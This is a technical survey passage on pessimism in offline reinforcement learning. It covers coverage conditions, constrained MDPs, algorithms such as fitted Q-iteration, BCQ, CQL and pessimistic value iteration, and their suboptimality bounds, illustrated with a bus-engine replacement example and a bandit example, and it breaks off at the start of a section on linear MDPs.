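# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning: suboptimality bounds and their extension to safety constraints

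## Decision problems, logged data and constraints

Offline reinforcement learning is the problem of choosing a rule for sequential decisions from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, without collecting new data. For example, a hospital may want to improve its dosing rule from treatment records because it cannot assign doses at random, or a firm may want to set prices from transaction logs because it is unwilling to run price experiments. Older papers call the subject batch reinforcement learning.

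Logged data show only the outcomes of the decisions that were made, while a rule worth finding usually makes different ones. A common response is pessimism, which means judging each candidate rule by the lowest value that is plausible given the data. Theorists have proved bounds on how far a rule chosen this way can fall short of the best one. Many applications also limit a quantity such as drug toxicity or carbon emissions, and it is not obvious that the same bounds hold when the rule must stay within that limit.

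### Markov decision processes

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution ρ over starting states, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for the next state s'. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Unless stated otherwise, rewards lie between 0 and 1.

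Papers define the total reward in one of two ways. In the finite-horizon version, the basic setting of *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a decision-maker acts for H steps and the total is the sum of the rewards. Rewards and transitions may differ from step to step. In the discounted version, the process never ends, and the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The total then cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which plays much the same role in the bounds as H.

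The value function V^π(s) is the expected total reward from state s under policy π. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. J_r(π) is the average of V^π over the starting states. The best policy is π*, and its Q-function is Q*.

What ties these quantities together is the Bellman update. It takes any guess f at the Q-function and returns a new one:

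(Bf)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) max_{a'} f(s',a')

The Bellman optimality operator adds the current reward to the discounted value, according to f, of acting as well as possible next. Each application shrinks the gap between two guesses by at least the factor γ, so repeating it leads to Q*. With a finite horizon there is no discount, and the calculation runs backwards from the last step. The operator for evaluating a fixed policy replaces the maximum with an average over that policy's actions.

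Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works with a two-state example small enough to check by hand. A manager sees a bus engine with low or high mileage and either keeps or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and with probability 0.5 the engine moves to high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacement costs 0.5 in either state and brings the mileage back to low. The discount factor is 0.9. (The replacement reward of −0.5 falls outside the usual range, but only the scale of the numbers depends on that.)

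The best policy keeps at low mileage and replaces at high mileage. Its values are 5.3448 from low mileage and 4.3103 from high. At high mileage, one Bellman update gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.3103 = 4.079 for keeping and −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.3448 = 4.310 for replacing, so replacing is better.

A table can hold the values for two states, but realistic problems have far too many states for this, so an algorithm searches a class of functions instead. These are often linear functions of a feature vector φ(s,a), whose d entries describe the state and action. Theorems then need assumptions about the class. Realizability means that the class contains the true function to be learned, for example Q*. Bellman completeness means that applying the Bellman update to any function in the class gives a function also in the class. Enlarging the class makes realizability easier to satisfy but can break completeness, because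 the update of each added function must also be in the class. Steier remarks that practitioners can rarely check completeness.

### The log and the shortfall

An offline dataset holds n records of the form (s, a, r, s'), each with an added cost if the problem has constraints. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the records. Most proofs assume that the state-action pairs are independent draws from one data distribution μ(s,a). This is a simplification, because real logs are trajectories in which each record depends on the one before. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, motivate the independence assumption by the random shuffling of stored experience in practical algorithms.

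The learner computes a policy π̂ from the log. Its suboptimality is J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂), the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one. Some theorems bound the average of this quantity over possible datasets. Others show that it is below some ε with probability at least 1−δ, which is a stronger assurance for someone who has only one dataset.

Estimating each action's value from the log and choosing the highest estimate can select a bad action even when almost all the data concern the best one. Rashidinejad and colleagues give an example with a single state. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the others give 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. The log contains the good action many times and each bad one perhaps once. A bad action seen once has a 25% chance of an average reward of 1. If there are ten such actions, the chance that at least one has a higher average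 than the good action is about 94%.

Longer problems make this worse. The new policy visits states and actions in different proportions from the log, a mismatch called distribution shift, and its estimated value depends on the states and actions where the proportions differ most. The maximum in the Bellman update favours actions whose values were overestimated by chance, and as Rawat explains, each further update carries the error back to earlier states.

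### Measuring coverage

To say how serious the shift is, one needs a description of where a policy goes. The occupancy measure of π is the discounted frequency with which it visits each pair:

d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a under π)

The factor 1−γ makes the entries of d^π sum to one. In the finite-horizon version, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses a separate measure d_h^π(s,a) for each step h, which is the probability of being at (s,a) at that step. In both versions, value is a weighted sum of rewards. In the discounted case, J_r(π) = Σ d^π(s,a) r(s,a) / (1−γ).

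A policy's density ratio, d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a), is its occupancy measure divided by the data distribution. Rashidinejad and colleagues define C^π as the largest value of this ratio over all state-action pairs, and C* as that value for an optimal policy. Partial coverage, also called single-policy concentrability, means that C^π is finite for one chosen comparison policy. This is usually an optimal policy, in which case the condition is that C* is finite. Full coverage, or all-policy concentrability, requires a single finite bound on C^π that holds for every policy under consideration.

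In the engine example, a log can cover the best policy without covering every policy. Suppose the behaviour policy replaced one in ten high-mileage engines and no low-mileage ones, that every engine started with low mileage, and that μ is the occupancy measure of this policy. Then the log has 29.7% of its weight on keeping at low mileage, 63.3% on keeping at high mileage and 7.0% on replacing at high mileage. The best policy has 69.0% of its weight on keeping at low mileage and 31.0% on replacing at high mileage. The ratios of its weights to the log's are 2.32 and 4.41, so C* = 4.41. Full coverage fails because a policy that replaces low-mileage engines visits a pair that the log does not contain.

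If the behaviour policy also replaces one low-mileage engine in a hundred, C* barely changes, to 4.43. The coefficient needed to bound every policy becomes finite, but it is about 334 because of a policy that no sensible manager would consider. An error bound that grows with C* is much more useful here than one that grows with the all-policy coefficient.

When C* = 1, the logged data has the same distribution as data from the optimal policy, and imitation is enough. If μ puts at least μ_min on every pair, C* is at most 1/μ_min. If the behaviour policy had never replaced an engine, C* would be infinite, and Steier notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. Computing C* requires knowing the optimal policy, which is what the learner is trying to find. Some algorithms don't need C*, while others require an upper bound on it as an input.

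### Adding a limit on cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has, besides the reward, a cost c(s,a) between 0 and 1 and a limit b. With J_c(π) for the expected total cost, computed in the same way as J_r(π), the problem is:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b

If there are several constraints, each has its own cost c_i and limit b_i. Each limit applies to the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still incur a large cost in a single run.

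Many papers write constraints as lower bounds on a utility. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025), for example, requires (1−γ)J_u(π) ≥ τ for a utility u between 0 and 1. Substituting the cost c = 1−u gives (1−γ)J_c(π) ≤ 1−τ, or J_c(π) ≤ b with b = (1−τ)/(1−γ). All constraints from here on are in this cost form.

For a constrained problem, suboptimality compares the learned policy π̂ with π*, the best policy that satisfies the constraints. A second measure is also needed, the constraint violation, which is the amount by which J_c(π̂) exceeds b, or zero if it does not.

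Occupancy measures turn the CMDP into a linear program, that is, a linear objective with linear constraints. The unknowns are the numbers d(s,a) ≥ 0:

maximise Σ d(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to Σ_a d(s,a) = (1−γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') d(s',a') for every state s,

and Σ d(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1−γ)b

The middle line, the flow constraint, equates the weight on a state with the weight that arrives there from the start or from other states. A given d satisfies it exactly when d is the occupancy measure of some policy. Dividing a solution d(s,a) by the total weight on state s gives π(a|s). If any policy meets the limit, an optimal one exists, because the feasible set is closed and bounded. A standard solver can solve the problem when P is known, but the offline learner has only the log and must estimate the flow constraint from it.

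### Why the best constrained policy may randomise

In an unconstrained MDP, some deterministic policy is always optimal from every starting state at once. A cost limit changes this, as *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) notes, citing Eitan Altman's 1999 work on CMDPs. In Rawat's engine example, suppose each replacement has a cost of 1, the engine starts at low mileage, and the limit is b = 2 expected discounted replacements (Rawat states the same limit as 0.2, on the scale where occupancies sum to one). The last column gives C^π under the first log described above, which contains no low-mileage replacements.

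| Policy | Return J_r | Cost J_c | C^π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never replace | 3.45 | 0 | 1.29 |
| Always replace at high mileage | 5.34 | 3.10 | 4.41 |
| Always replace at low mileage | −5.00 | 10.00 | infinite |
| Replace at high mileage with probability 0.407 | 4.67 | 2.00 | 2.84 |

Never replacing is the only deterministic policy within the limit, and it uses none of the allowance. Randomising the replacement decision at high mileage uses the allowance exactly and earns 35% more. The comparison policy that the data must cover is now the constrained optimum, which lowers the coverage coefficient from 4.41 to 2.84.

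The second row shows that suboptimality alone is not enough to evaluate a policy under a constraint. That policy has a suboptimality of −0.67 relative to the constrained optimum. It appears better than the best policy that satisfies the constraint because it exceeds the limit by 1.10.

The averages would be the same if each engine were randomly assigned a single policy, "always replace at high mileage" with probability 0.644 and "never replace" otherwise. Rawat notes that, in general, an optimal policy under K constraints needs to mix at most K+1 deterministic policies. A limit on expected cost therefore allows nearly two thirds of the engines to run under a policy that exceeds that limit. This is probably acceptable for a fleet budget, but it may well not be for a toxic drug.

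### Prices, slack and the Slater condition

The usual way to handle the limit is to put a price on it. The Lagrangian is

L(π,λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b)

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, maximising over policies is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. The optimal multiplier λ* is the one that makes the best achievable Lagrangian as small as possible. Strong duality is the statement that this smallest value equals the value of the constrained problem.

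For the engine, λ* = 0.609, so permitting one more replacement increases the optimal return by 0.609. (Rawat reports 6.0909, which is per unit of cost on the normalised scale.) At λ*, the first two policies in the table tie, each with a penalised value of 3.4545. Always replacing at high mileage is optimal if λ is slightly lower, and never replacing is optimal if it is slightly higher. No value of λ produces a deterministic policy that meets the limit of 2 exactly, so algorithms that search over λ usually return a mixture of the policies they pass through. The method of Ko and colleagues, for example, outputs a policy drawn uniformly at random from all its rounds.

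Theorems about such algorithms commonly assume the Slater condition, which requires some policy π̄ to satisfy every constraint with positive slack ζ, so that J_c(π̄) ≤ b − ζ. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) states this as strict feasibility and gives it as the reason strong duality holds. Finite problems do not need this assumption, since finite-dimensional linear programs have strong duality without any such condition, as *A Lagrangian Approach to Optimal Randomization* (2025) notes.

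What the slack does provide is a ceiling on the price. By strong duality, J_r(π*) is at least L(π̄,λ*), which is at least J_r(π̄) + λ* ζ. Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (J_r(π*) − J_r(π̄)) / ζ ≤ 1/((1−γ)ζ)

or H/ζ with a finite horizon. Never replacing has slack 2 in the engine problem, and the first inequality gives (4.6727 − 3.4545)/2 = 0.609, which happens to be exact. With b = 0 there would be no slack, and every price from 0.609 upwards would be optimal. An algorithm needs some finite range in which to search for λ, and errors in the estimated cost enter the Lagrangian multiplied by λ, so a small ζ tends to make guarantees worse. Ko and colleagues observe that if any feasible policy exists, loosening the limit by a chosen amount creates that much slack. That helps only where a violation of the original limit is tolerable.

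A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy for the current Lagrange multiplier and updating the multiplier, raising it if the policy's estimated cost is above b and lowering it if the cost is below b. This is routine when P is known. With only a log, each multiplier update depends on an estimate of the current policy's cost, and the log may cover that policy poorly.

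## Offline learning up to 2020: full coverage and the first pessimistic algorithms

Until about 2020, theorists mostly assumed that the log covered every policy. Practitioners ran similar algorithms on logs with far less coverage, and the learned policies were often worse than the ones that had produced the data.

### Fitted Q-iteration

Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) carries out the Bellman update by regression. It starts from any function f_0 in the chosen class F and repeats two steps:

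1. For each record (s, a, r, s'), compute the target r + γ max_{a'} f_{k−1}(s',a').
2. Let f_k be the function in F whose values at the logged pairs (s,a) have the smallest average squared distance from the targets.

After the last round, the learned policy takes the action with the highest f_k in each state. Each target is noisy because s' is a single draw, but its mean given (s,a) is (Bf_{k−1})(s,a), so each regression estimates one Bellman update. Many later methods build on this loop, including Le and colleagues' 2019 method for constrained problems.

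The regression cannot represent its target if Bf_{k−1} lies outside F. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) analyses a closely related algorithm that fits state values and can draw samples from a simulator at any state. It points to small examples in which the iterates diverge even though F contains the optimal value function, so realizability is not enough for this kind of algorithm. Its bounds depend instead on the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance between the Bellman update of a function in F and the closest function in F, which is zero under Bellman completeness. The bounds also need a finite concentrability coefficient, which limits how much probability future states can have where the sampling distribution has little.

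Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, gave a cleaner result for a fixed log. They assume full coverage, with a constant C that bounds the density ratio of every policy at every step. If F is finite and complete, then after enough rounds, with probability at least 1−δ,

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ (constant / (1−γ)³) · √(C ln(|F|/δ) / n)

If completeness holds only approximately, the bound gains a term that more data cannot remove.

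The proof begins with the regression error f_k − Bf_{k−1}, which is small on average over μ even without coverage. But the error of f_k relative to Q* also includes γ times the error of f_{k−1} at the next state and an action that depends on f_{k−1}. Tracing these errors back through the rounds therefore involves distributions other than μ, and each switch from μ to another distribution can multiply the mean squared error by C.

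The last step turns the error in f into a loss for the greedy policy. The loss adds up over the states that π̂ visits, and at each of them

Q*(s,π*(s)) − Q*(s,π̂(s)) ≤ [Q*(s,π*(s)) − f(s,π*(s))] + [f(s,π̂(s)) − Q*(s,π̂(s))]

because π̂ picks the action with the highest f. This is where the proof needs full coverage. Both π̂ and the policies in the earlier rounds depend on the random log, so nobody can say in advance which ones the log must cover, and C has to hold for all of them. The second bracket is the overestimation of the chosen action, and it would do no harm if f never exceeded Q*.

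In the engine example, the log with one low-mileage replacement in a hundred has C = 334 and C* = 4.43. The number of records needed is proportional to C, so replacing C with C* in the bound would reduce that number by a factor of about 75. Neither record count is much use for planning. Even for this two-state problem, with γ = 0.9 and a shortfall of a tenth of the maximum return, the formula with C gives about 330 million records, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

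The gap between C and C* can be much wider in problems with longer horizons. In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2020) point out that C can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the coefficient would be small if computed only over good policies.

Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, though. Chen and Jiang consider a tree of decisions with |A| branches at each node and depth H of about 1/(1−γ), where every leaf gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 except one, which does so slightly more often. Finding that leaf takes on the order of |A|^H samples, whatever data distribution one chooses beforehand. The argument depends on an adversary placing the good leaf after seeing the distribution, so it does not rule out success with a dataset that happens to sample that leaf often, which is the case partial coverage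 describes.

### Extrapolation error

A neural network estimates a value for every state-action pair, including pairs missing from the log. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting error extrapolation error. They also identify two milder causes of this error: too few records to estimate the transition probabilities, and a regression that gives most weight to pairs the new policy rarely visits.

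The engine example shows how the error spreads. Suppose the log has no low-mileage replacements and the fitted function happens to assign them a value of 8, when the true value is 4.31. One Bellman update then raises the estimate for replacing at high mileage from 4.31 to 6.70 and the estimate for keeping at low mileage from 5.34 to 6.54, so both estimates are now wrong even though the log covers these pairs. The greedy policy replaces every low-mileage engine, with an estimated return of 8 and an actual return of −5.

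Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. They trained agents without any interaction on three kinds of data:

- the full record of another DDPG agent's training over a million steps, with a lot of random noise in its actions for variety
- the growing record of a DDPG agent that was training at the same time on the same data
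- a million transitions from a fully trained agent

In all three settings, the offline agent did significantly worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second setting is the most informative because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same records and only one of them chose the actions, yet the performance gap was large in every trial. With the expert data, the offline agent soon moved to actions that the expert never took.

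An agent that can act corrects such mistakes as a side effect of trying the overrated action, because it gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. An offline agent can't make this correction because it can't try the action.

Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the log, allows small adjustments to them and takes the proposal with the highest estimated value. The method ranges from imitation, with one proposal and no adjustment, to ordinary Q-learning, with unlimited proposals and adjustments. BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in all their tasks. The theory covers a table-based version in deterministic finite problems where, unlike in problems with random transitions, one record of a state-action pair is enough to determine its transition. This version does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any logged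 state.

The failure also occurred outside robotics. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that on several Atari games the existing algorithms performed worse than the policy that produced the data. A version of BCQ for discrete actions did best.

### Falling back on a baseline

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, seek a policy that is not much worse than a known baseline, usually the behaviour policy, which is a more modest goal than optimality. Their algorithm, SPIBB, counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data. If a pair appears fewer times than a threshold N, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the state's remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that appear at least N times.

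Suppose the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the log contains them 40, 25 and 3 times. With a count threshold of N = 10, the third action keeps its probability of 0.2 however good or bad it looks, and the better of the other two gets 0.8. A second variant would also take the 0.2 away if the third action looked worse. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) reports that the second variant does better in experiments but lacks the first's safety proof.

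The theorem for the first variant guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy's value is at most a stated margin below the baseline's. A larger N makes the margin smaller but leaves less room to improve on the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves similar bounds for a baseline estimated from the log, which is useful when the baseline policy itself was not recorded. These results compare the new policy only with the baseline, so if the baseline is poor, a policy can satisfy the bounds and still be far from optimal.

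### Penalties in a learned model

Two algorithms from 2020 learn a model of the transitions and build caution into it. Both train an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state, then search for a good policy in simulation.

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a pair is unknown if the networks' predictions for it differ by more than a threshold. An unknown pair sends the simulation to an absorbing state called HALT, with a reward of −κ, so a policy that strays from the data scores badly.

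*MOPO* (Yu et al., 2020) uses a graded penalty, replacing the reward with r(s,a) − λu(s,a), where u(s,a) measures the model's uncertainty. If u bounds the model's error, the penalised return in simulation is a lower bound on the true return, and the gap is proportional to the uncertainty the policy encounters. The policy with the highest penalised return is therefore nearly as good as any policy that keeps to state-action pairs with small u. If the optimal policy is one of these, the learned policy is nearly optimal, however badly the model predicts the results of other policies.

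This is close to a guarantee under partial coverage, but it takes u as given. In practice, MOPO relies on ensemble heuristics for u (*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*, 2024). Networks trained on the same log can agree and still be wrong, and then the penalty is too small and the lower bound fails. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later proved a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also learns the reward and defines the known pairs differently.

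### Lower values without a model

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs no transition model. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the regression that pushes values down on the actions the current policy prefers and up on the actions in the log. Write β for the behaviour policy and α for the weight of the term. Without approximation error, each update then lowers the value of a state by

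α Σ_a (π(a|s) − β(a|s))² / β(a|s)

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the sum is the Pearson χ² divergence between the two policies. It is zero if π equals β. In the engine example, β replaces one in ten high-mileage engines and the best policy replaces all of them, so the sum is 0.9²/0.1 + 0.9²/0.9 = 9. For a given α, the reduction does not depend on the number of records in the log.

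Kumar and colleagues proved that the estimated value of each successive policy is a lower bound on its true value, provided the policy changes slowly. This protects against overestimation but does not by itself bound suboptimality, because a lower bound can be far too low for good policies as well.

Liu and colleagues changed the Bellman update instead. Their algorithms, MBS-PI and MBS-QI, estimate the data distribution and assign a value of zero to any state-action pair whose estimated density is below a threshold. When rewards are non-negative, zero is the worst possible return, so a policy gains nothing by leaving the supported region. In the engine log with C = 334, a threshold of 1% excludes low-mileage replacement and reduces the largest density ratio of any remaining policy to 4.43. The guarantee is relative to the best policy that stays within the region, and it doesn't require the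 data to cover policies that leave it. However, the user has to choose the threshold, and a value above about 7% would also exclude high-mileage replacement, which the best policy uses.

### Why pessimism helps, and what was missing

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, gave a common explanation for these methods. It starts from any choice among options x with true values f(x) and estimates f̂(x). If x* is the best option and x̂ has the highest estimate, then for every x

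f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] + max_{x'} (f̂(x') − f(x'))

The first two terms are small if there is at least one good option that the estimates do not undervalue much, but the last term is small only if the estimates do not overvalue any option much.

Now let the options be policies, and let U(π) be a high-probability bound on the error in π's estimated value. An uncertainty-aware algorithm subtracts α times the estimated one-step uncertainty at every Bellman update, with α between 0 and 1. Buckman and colleagues show that its suboptimality is at most

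min_π { J_r(π*) − J_r(π) + (1+α) U(π) } + (1−α) max_π U(π)

At α = 0 there is no pessimism, and the bound again requires full coverage because it includes the maximum of U over all policies. At α = 1 the maximum disappears, and taking π = π* gives a bound of 2U(π*). If U is 0.3 for the optimal policy and 4 for the worst-covered one, the bound is at most 4.3 at α = 0 and at most 0.6 at α = 1. They expect the best α to lie between the extremes in general, although the bound is never larger at α = 1 than at a smaller α, since no U(π) exceeds the maximum.

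A proximal algorithm instead penalises distance from the logged policy. Buckman and colleagues show that this is equivalent to an uncertainty penalty with the one-step uncertainty set everywhere to its maximum value, 1/(1−γ). The penalty does not depend on the number of records, so even unlimited data need not lead to the optimal policy. They classify BCQ and CQL as proximal. They list SPIBB both as proximal and as related to uncertainty-aware methods. The second seems the better fit, because SPIBB's restrictions lift as the counts grow.

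Their gridworld experiments matched the theory's predictions. The uncertainty-aware algorithm did best and approached the optimum as the log grew, while the proximal one stayed close to imitation. On four small Atari-like games, they could test only the proximal algorithm because they knew of no usable uncertainty estimate for neural networks. It generally imitated good data and improved somewhat on exploratory data. In one game, Freeway, it barely beat imitation even though the method without pessimism was nearly optimal on the same data, so pessimism can reduce performance when the log is varied enough.

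The bound 2U(π*) holds without a coverage assumption, since U(π*) is large if the log covers the optimal policy poorly. But its size depends on the choice of U, and Buckman and colleagues did not show that it was close to the best any offline algorithm could achieve. The field still lacked a bound that needed no coverage assumption, used a penalty computable from the log in large state spaces, and had a matching lower bound.

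## Pessimistic value iteration and its suboptimality bound (2020–2021)

The general argument for pessimism takes only a few lines. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, start from any estimate Ĵ(π) of each policy's value and let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimate. Then

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) = [J_r(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J_r(π̂)]

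The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest estimate. If Ĵ never exceeds the true value, the last bracket is at most zero too, which leaves

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ J_r(π*) − Ĵ(π*)

The learner therefore loses at most the amount by which Ĵ undervalues the best policy. This bound doesn't depend on how much Ĵ undervalues the other policies, so the log doesn't have to cover them, whereas the analysis of fitted Q-iteration required it to.

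There are several ways to construct such an Ĵ. Li and colleagues use a confidence set, a collection of models that contains the true one with high probability, and set Ĵ for each policy to its lowest value under any model in the set. Another way is to subtract a penalty from an ordinary estimate of the policy's value.

A lower bound is useful only if its penalty is small where the log has a lot of data and large where it has little. Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting the same large constant from every policy's estimate would produce a valid lower bound, but the same policy would still come first. The bound on the loss would grow by that constant.

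### A bandit example

The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, which has one state and one decision, and whose actions are called arms. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1. One arm has a mean reward of 0.6 and was pulled 10,000 times in the logged data. Another 100 arms each have a mean reward of 0.5 and were pulled 4 times each.

Each poor arm has a 1 in 16 chance of giving a reward of 1 on all four pulls. The chance that at least one of the hundred does so is 1 − (15/16)^100, or 99.8%. The good arm's average will be very close to 0.6, so a learner that picks the highest average almost always picks a poor arm and loses 0.1, and more data on the good arm would not help.

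Hoeffding's inequality gives each arm a lower bound equal to its average reward minus √(ln(101/0.05)/(2N)), where N is the arm's number of pulls. All 101 bounds hold together with at least 95% probability. The subtracted term is 0.0195 for the good arm and 0.975 for each of the others. The good arm's lower bound is then about 0.58, while no poor arm's can exceed 0.025, even if its average is 1. A learner that picks the highest lower bound therefore picks the good arm, so its actual loss is zero. The general argument limits the loss to about 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02.

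The good arm's penalty depends on the number of poor arms only through the logarithm, so a million poor arms would raise it from 0.0195 to just 0.029.

Buckman and colleagues use a similar example and argue that problems with many states resemble it, with deterministic policies in place of arms. Twenty states with two actions each allow about a million such policies. In a realistic task, most policies are bad and the logged data often come from a few similar policies, so some bad policy is likely to look good by chance. The analogy probably overstates the danger somewhat, because policies that agree in most states share most of their data, while bandit arms share none.

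### The algorithm

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the argument to sequential problems with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). Their setting has a finite horizon H and a log of K trajectories. Here the Bellman update acts on a function V of the next state:

(B_h V)(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_{s'} P_h(s'|s,a) V(s')

PEVI sets V̂_{H+1} = 0 and works backwards from step h = H to step h = 1:

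1. From the log, compute an estimate B̂_h V̂_{h+1} of the update B_h V̂_{h+1}, and a penalty Γ_h(s,a).
2. Subtract the penalty from the estimate.
3. Clip the result to the range from 0 to H−h+1, the most that the remaining steps can pay. Call it Q̂_h.
4. Let π̂_h take the action with the highest Q̂_h in each state.
5. Let V̂_h(s) be that highest value.

Without the penalty, PEVI would be ordinary value iteration with estimated updates. The penalty is the same quantity that many online algorithms add as a bonus to encourage the agent to try uncertain actions, but PEVI subtracts it.

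The theory places one condition on the penalty. Γ is an uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1−δ,

|(B̂_h V̂_{h+1})(s,a) − (B_h V̂_{h+1})(s,a)| ≤ Γ_h(s,a) for every s, a and h at once

This concerns the error of a single update applied to V̂_{h+1}, the function the algorithm has just computed, so there is no need to bound the error in a whole policy's value directly.

The condition on the data is also weak. Jin and colleagues require the dataset to be compliant, meaning that each reward and next state follow the true MDP given the current state and action. The data collector could choose actions in any way, including by adapting them to earlier results, so the records need not be independent and can come from an agent that was still learning.

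### Three sources of loss

To see what the penalty does, let

ι_h(s,a) = (B_h V̂_{h+1})(s,a) − Q̂_h(s,a)

This is positive where Q̂_h is too low and negative where it is too high. Jin and colleagues prove that the suboptimality of π̂ is exactly

−Σ_h E_π̂[ι_h(s_h,a_h)] + Σ_h E_π*[ι_h(s_h,a_h)] + Σ_h E_π*[Q̂_h(s_h,a_h) − V̂_h(s_h)]

where E_π is the average over trajectories of π in the true MDP. They call the three sums, in this order, the spurious correlation, the intrinsic uncertainty and the optimisation error.

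The proof follows a policy π along a trajectory and adds up V̂_h(s_h) − r_h − V̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) over the steps. The intermediate V̂ terms cancel, leaving V̂_1(s_1) minus the total reward. On average, r_h + V̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) equals the Bellman update at (s_h,a_h), which by definition is Q̂_h + ι_h. Hence

V̂_1(s_1) − V_1^π(s_1) = Σ_h E_π[V̂_h(s_h) − Q̂_h(s_h,a_h)] − Σ_h E_π[ι_h(s_h,a_h)]

When π = π̂, the first sum on the right is zero, because V̂_h is the value of Q̂_h at the action π̂ takes. Subtracting the equation for π* from the one for π̂ gives the decomposition.

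The optimisation error is never positive, since V̂_h(s) is the highest value of Q̂_h in state s. The intrinsic uncertainty averages the errors along the path of π*, which does not depend on the log, so chance errors don't tend to concentrate there. The spurious correlation is more troublesome because π̂ and the errors come from the same data, and π̂ favours actions whose values happen to be overestimated.

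The bandit example shows the difference. Suppose the good arm's average is exactly 0.6 and the luckiest poor arm's is 1.

| Source of loss | Choosing the highest average | Choosing the highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0 | 0.02 |
| Optimisation error | −0.40 | 0 |
| Suboptimality | 0.10 | 0 |

Every arm's average is an unbiased estimate of its mean, yet the average of the arm that wins is too high by 0.5.

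### The bound

If Γ is an uncertainty quantifier, then 0 ≤ ι_h ≤ 2Γ_h at every state and action. Before clipping, ι_h equals Γ_h plus an estimation error whose size is at most Γ_h, so the bounds hold. Clipping preserves these bounds. Raising a negative estimate to zero reduces ι_h but cannot make it negative, because the true update is non-negative when rewards and V̂_{h+1} are, as they are here. The upper limit has no effect, because the penalised estimate never exceeds the true update.

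With ι_h never negative, the spurious correlation is at most zero. Only the intrinsic uncertainty remains, and

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h,a_h)]

The factor of 2 appears because the estimate can be too low by Γ_h through bad luck, and the algorithm then subtracts another Γ_h.

The bound has the same form as Buckman and colleagues' 2U(π*), but it reduces the task to finding a valid penalty for a one-step regression. It depends only on how uncertain the updates are along the best policy's path, although the algorithm does not know that path. Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property.

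Pessimism also means that bad data does little harm. Buckman and colleagues compare a small set of expert trajectories with the same set plus many random ones. Imitation learning gets worse when the random trajectories are added because it copies whatever is in the data, but an algorithm that penalises uncertainty behaves much as it would on the expert data alone.

The proof does not use the optimality of π*, so J_r(π) − J_r(π̂) is at most 2 Σ_h E_π[Γ_h] for any policy π. If the log covers the best policy poorly but a decent policy well, π̂ is still nearly as good as the decent one.

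### Linear MDPs and the elliptical penalty

Jin and colleagues construct a valid penalty for linear MDPs. In these, a known vector φ(s,a) of d features, with length at most 1, determines the expected reward and the transitions:

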